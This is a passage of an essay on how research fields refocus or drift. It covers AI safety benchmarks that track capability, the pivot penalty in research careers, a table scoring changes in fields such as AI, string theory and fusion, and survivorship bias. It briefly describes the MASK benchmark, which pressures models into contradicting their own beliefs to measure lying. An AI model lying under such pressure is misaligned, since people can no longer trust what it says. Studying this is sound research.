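Some members of the *Safetywashing* group followed their own advice in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty from accuracy, two properties that TruthfulQA had mixed. They first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, then ask it about the same fact several times neutrally to establish what it believes. Only a statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

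Researchers have since disagreed about whether safety is one property or several. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Petrova and Burden tested 24 models in 904 scenarios and found that models behaving well in one category tended to behave well in the others. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a single factor explains only 47 percent of the variation across eight benchmarks and 134 models, and three factors describe it best.

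*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason for the difference. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of these for the main analysis. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, benchmarks with the same scoring format agreed more than benchmarks that were meant to measure the same thing, and the effect was largest when another AI did the marking. Petrova and Burden used one AI judge for every category, so part of their general factor may come from the marking.

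Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability, positively or negatively, than with each other. Accuracy on BBQ, for example, is often the only measure of bias that developers publish with a new model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

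Small samples can also mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour appeared to trade off against refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They also calculated that a program could score 0.69 on one benchmark's main metric by answering "unsafe" to every question, which would put it ahead of five of the 21 models tested.

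The correlation test is therefore best used as a warning. A high correlation with capability is a good reason to doubt that a rising score shows progress on safety, but a low one shows only that the benchmark measures something other than capability.

### What moving costs a researcher

A field may also keep its goal too long, and individual careers help explain why. In "The Pivot Penalty in Research" (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill, Dashun Wang, Benjamin Jones and colleagues measured the penalty for changing subject, using about 26 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and a large set of patents.

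For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those the author had cited in earlier work. If a and b are lists of how often each journal appears, the size of the pivot is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

An author's citation-change score is 0 when they cite the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 when none of the journals are the same. Someone who used to cite two journals equally and now cites only one of them scores 0.29.

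Papers whose authors had hardly moved were among the most cited 5 percent in their field and year 7.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for the largest pivots. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over the five decades. Weaker researchers might move more often, so Hill and colleagues also looked at events that pushed people to move, such as the retraction of work they had relied on and the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found the penalty.

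In The Unjournal's public review, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the evaluator praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting needed more study. The evaluator also suggested other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral applicants who changed discipline were less likely to be admitted, though a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of that penalty. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work, a benefit the study had looked for.

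These findings suggest that a field can keep its founding goal long after many of its members doubt it. Whoever leaves first loses citations at once, while any benefit to the field comes later and goes to everybody. Researchers also lose more citations the further they move, so those who leave have good reason to choose the nearest problem that suits their methods. A field can easily drift through a series of such moves, each too small to need defending. AI may strengthen the tendency to stay close to established work. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports on a study of 41 million papers by James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues, in which researchers who used AI published over three times as many articles as those who did not, but AI favoured established fields over new ideas.

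However, the study measures changes of subject, and a community can change its purpose while keeping the same subject. For example, Scherk and Schwarz turned a theory of hadrons into a theory of gravity with almost the same mathematics, and what they read probably changed much less than their goal did. We also can't infer from the penalty for one person who leaves a field what happens when the whole field moves and its readers move with it.

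### The cases scored

The table applies the five questions to each change, using what people could have known within about ten years of it, or by the date given. "Dropped" means the community openly gave up the founding goal, so the question does not apply. The March of Dimes is missing because it reached its goal.

| Change | Stated, with reasons | Path that could fail | Unexpected results | Measure tracks founding goal | Founding goal still pursued | Judgement |
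|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency proofs with ever larger ordinals | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Refocusing, then some drift |
| Proof mining | Yes | Dropped | Partly | Dropped | Yes | Refocusing |
| Reverse mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refocusing |
| Machine translation to computational linguistics, 1966 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Refocusing, partly forced by money |
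| General AI to specialised programs, by 1995 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Refocusing, then drift |
| String theory: hadrons to gravity, 1974 | Yes | Dropped | Yes | Dropped | By rivals | Refocusing |
| String theory: unification to tools, by 2016 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Drift, later defended |
| Proton decay to neutrinos, 1980s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refocusing |
| Fusion energy to plasma science, 1996 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Open, but mostly about money |
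| Molecular manufacturing to nanoscale science, 2000 | No | No | Yes | No | Barely | Close to drift |
| Human Brain Project to shared tools, 2015 | Yes | Dropped | Partly | Dropped | Yes | Refocusing |
| MIRI: agent foundations to policy, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Too early | Partly | Yes, elsewhere | Refocusing |
| Scalable oversight to measurable failures, by 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Refocusing, at risk of drift |
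| Interpretability to near-term safety work, 2025–26 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Refocusing |

Some of these scores are debatable. Scalable oversight gets "No" for its measure because a benchmark that catches known failures cannot show whether people can supervise work that has no benchmark. MIRI gets "Yes" for its path because a halt would give other alignment work more time, and anyone can see whether governments agree to one. Interpretability gets "Partly" because DeepMind's test of a good proxy works only if teams keep applying it.

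Whether anyone still pursues the founding goal is a poor test for telling refocusing from drift, because a large field nearly always contains a few people who never gave up. A better test is what share of the money and new students they get. Unexpected results are also a poor test. String theorists surprised mathematicians while their field was drifting, and nanoscale scientists made real discoveries under a name borrowed from a different plan. Such results show that the work is good, but not whether it serves the founding goal.

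The path and measure tests do better, but partly because of how refocusing is defined. The definition includes a tie to the founding goal, so a test for that tie is bound to agree with the judgement of whether a community refocused or drifted.

### AI in 1995, then and now

The questions would have given mixed results for AI in 1995, when Nilsson complained that the field had lost sight of its main goal. Feigenbaum had given reasons for building specialised programs, but no comparable statement covered the field as a whole.

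Two paths back to general intelligence had arguments behind them. Lenat had forecast that by about the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn mainly by reading. This forecast could be tested, and Cyc was failing the test. Nilsson's own path, in which general programs would use specialised ones as tools, had no date or milestone, so nothing that happened in 1995 could have counted against it.

The field had surprised outsiders. TD-Gammon, a neural network that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM, had learned backgammon by playing against itself and become nearly as good as the best human players. In July 1995 a van from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98 percent of a drive across the United States. But *AI growing up*, an essay from later that decade, warns that people may mistake a machine that plays excellent chess for a superintelligence, and that researchers can misjudge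 the difficulty of a task just as badly.

AI failed on measurement. Researchers judged each program by its own task, and a backgammon program, for example, could not attempt a medical diagnosis. The method in *Safetywashing* would have been useless because it needs many programs that can all take the same tests.

Some people were still working on the founding goal. Besides Cyc, there was Soar, which Allen Newell and two colleagues had started in the 1980s as a single design for all kinds of thinking. Doyle's 1996 survey includes integrated designs of this sort under cognitive modelling. Brooks (2018), a roboticist who was building a humanoid robot at MIT at the time of Doyle's survey, thinks the goal of human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to the field during its first sixty years. If he is right, the founding goal kept bringing in people who then spent their careers on something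 else, which is roughly what one would expect in a drifting field.

A fair observer in 1995 would probably have agreed with Nilsson and put more money into Soar or Cyc. There was little evidence then that neural networks were more promising. TD-Gammon was impressive, but backgammon is a narrow game, and similar methods had done less well on other games.

The same record supports a very different judgment today. Neural networks, not hand-entered knowledge, led to general programs, and Nilsson was right that these would use tools. TD-Gammon now looks like one of the most important results of its time, since AlphaZero also learned by playing against itself. The measurement problem has also reversed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one general factor explains 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. This is a sign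 of success for AI, because general ability was the founding goal, but it is a warning sign if scores on a safety benchmark correlate with that factor.

The later success is weak evidence of whether AI researchers chose well before 1995. Nobody who built an expert system was following a plan that led to today's models. If computing power had stayed expensive, the same documents from 1995 would now be an example of drift.

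### Biased samples and lucky returns

Historians write about fields that became famous, and fame depends on the outcome. Suppose 100 communities changed their goals openly and 100 did so quietly, and 20 in each group did well. Historians might cover all 40 successes and half of the 80 open failures, because those left dated documents to study, but only 4 of the 80 quiet failures. In the published record, open changes would appear to succeed a third of the time (20 of 60) and quiet ones five times out of six (20 of 24), although openness made no difference. The real bias could run the other way, since people also enjoy writing about scandals. Fourteen well-known changes, several of them still under way, can't show how often drift does harm. A fair sample would start from a list of communities that had stalled at some date, chosen without regard to what became of them.

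A narrowed goal can also lead back to the founding one by accident. The IBM group that revived machine translation came from speech recognition, which ALPAC had not planned for. A strict funder who demanded an argument for how the work would lead back to the founding goal might have turned the group down, as the 1988 referee wanted to. The questions can help funders judge whether a choice was reasonable on the evidence of the time, but not whether it will succeed, so there is good reason to fund some work that fails them.

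An open announcement proves only that a community was candid. The European Commission openly announced both its decision to simulate a human brain and its later retreat, and neuroscientists had already explained why the first decision was a mistake. Candour can also become routine. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the sources of safetywashing, and if funders asked applicants to explain how their work would lead back to the founding goal, applicants would soon learn to write such explanations.

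A public statement gives readers something to check later. The Department of Energy's 1990 fusion plan assumed rising budgets, so when Congress cut fusion funding five years later, anyone who read the plan could see which assumption had failed.
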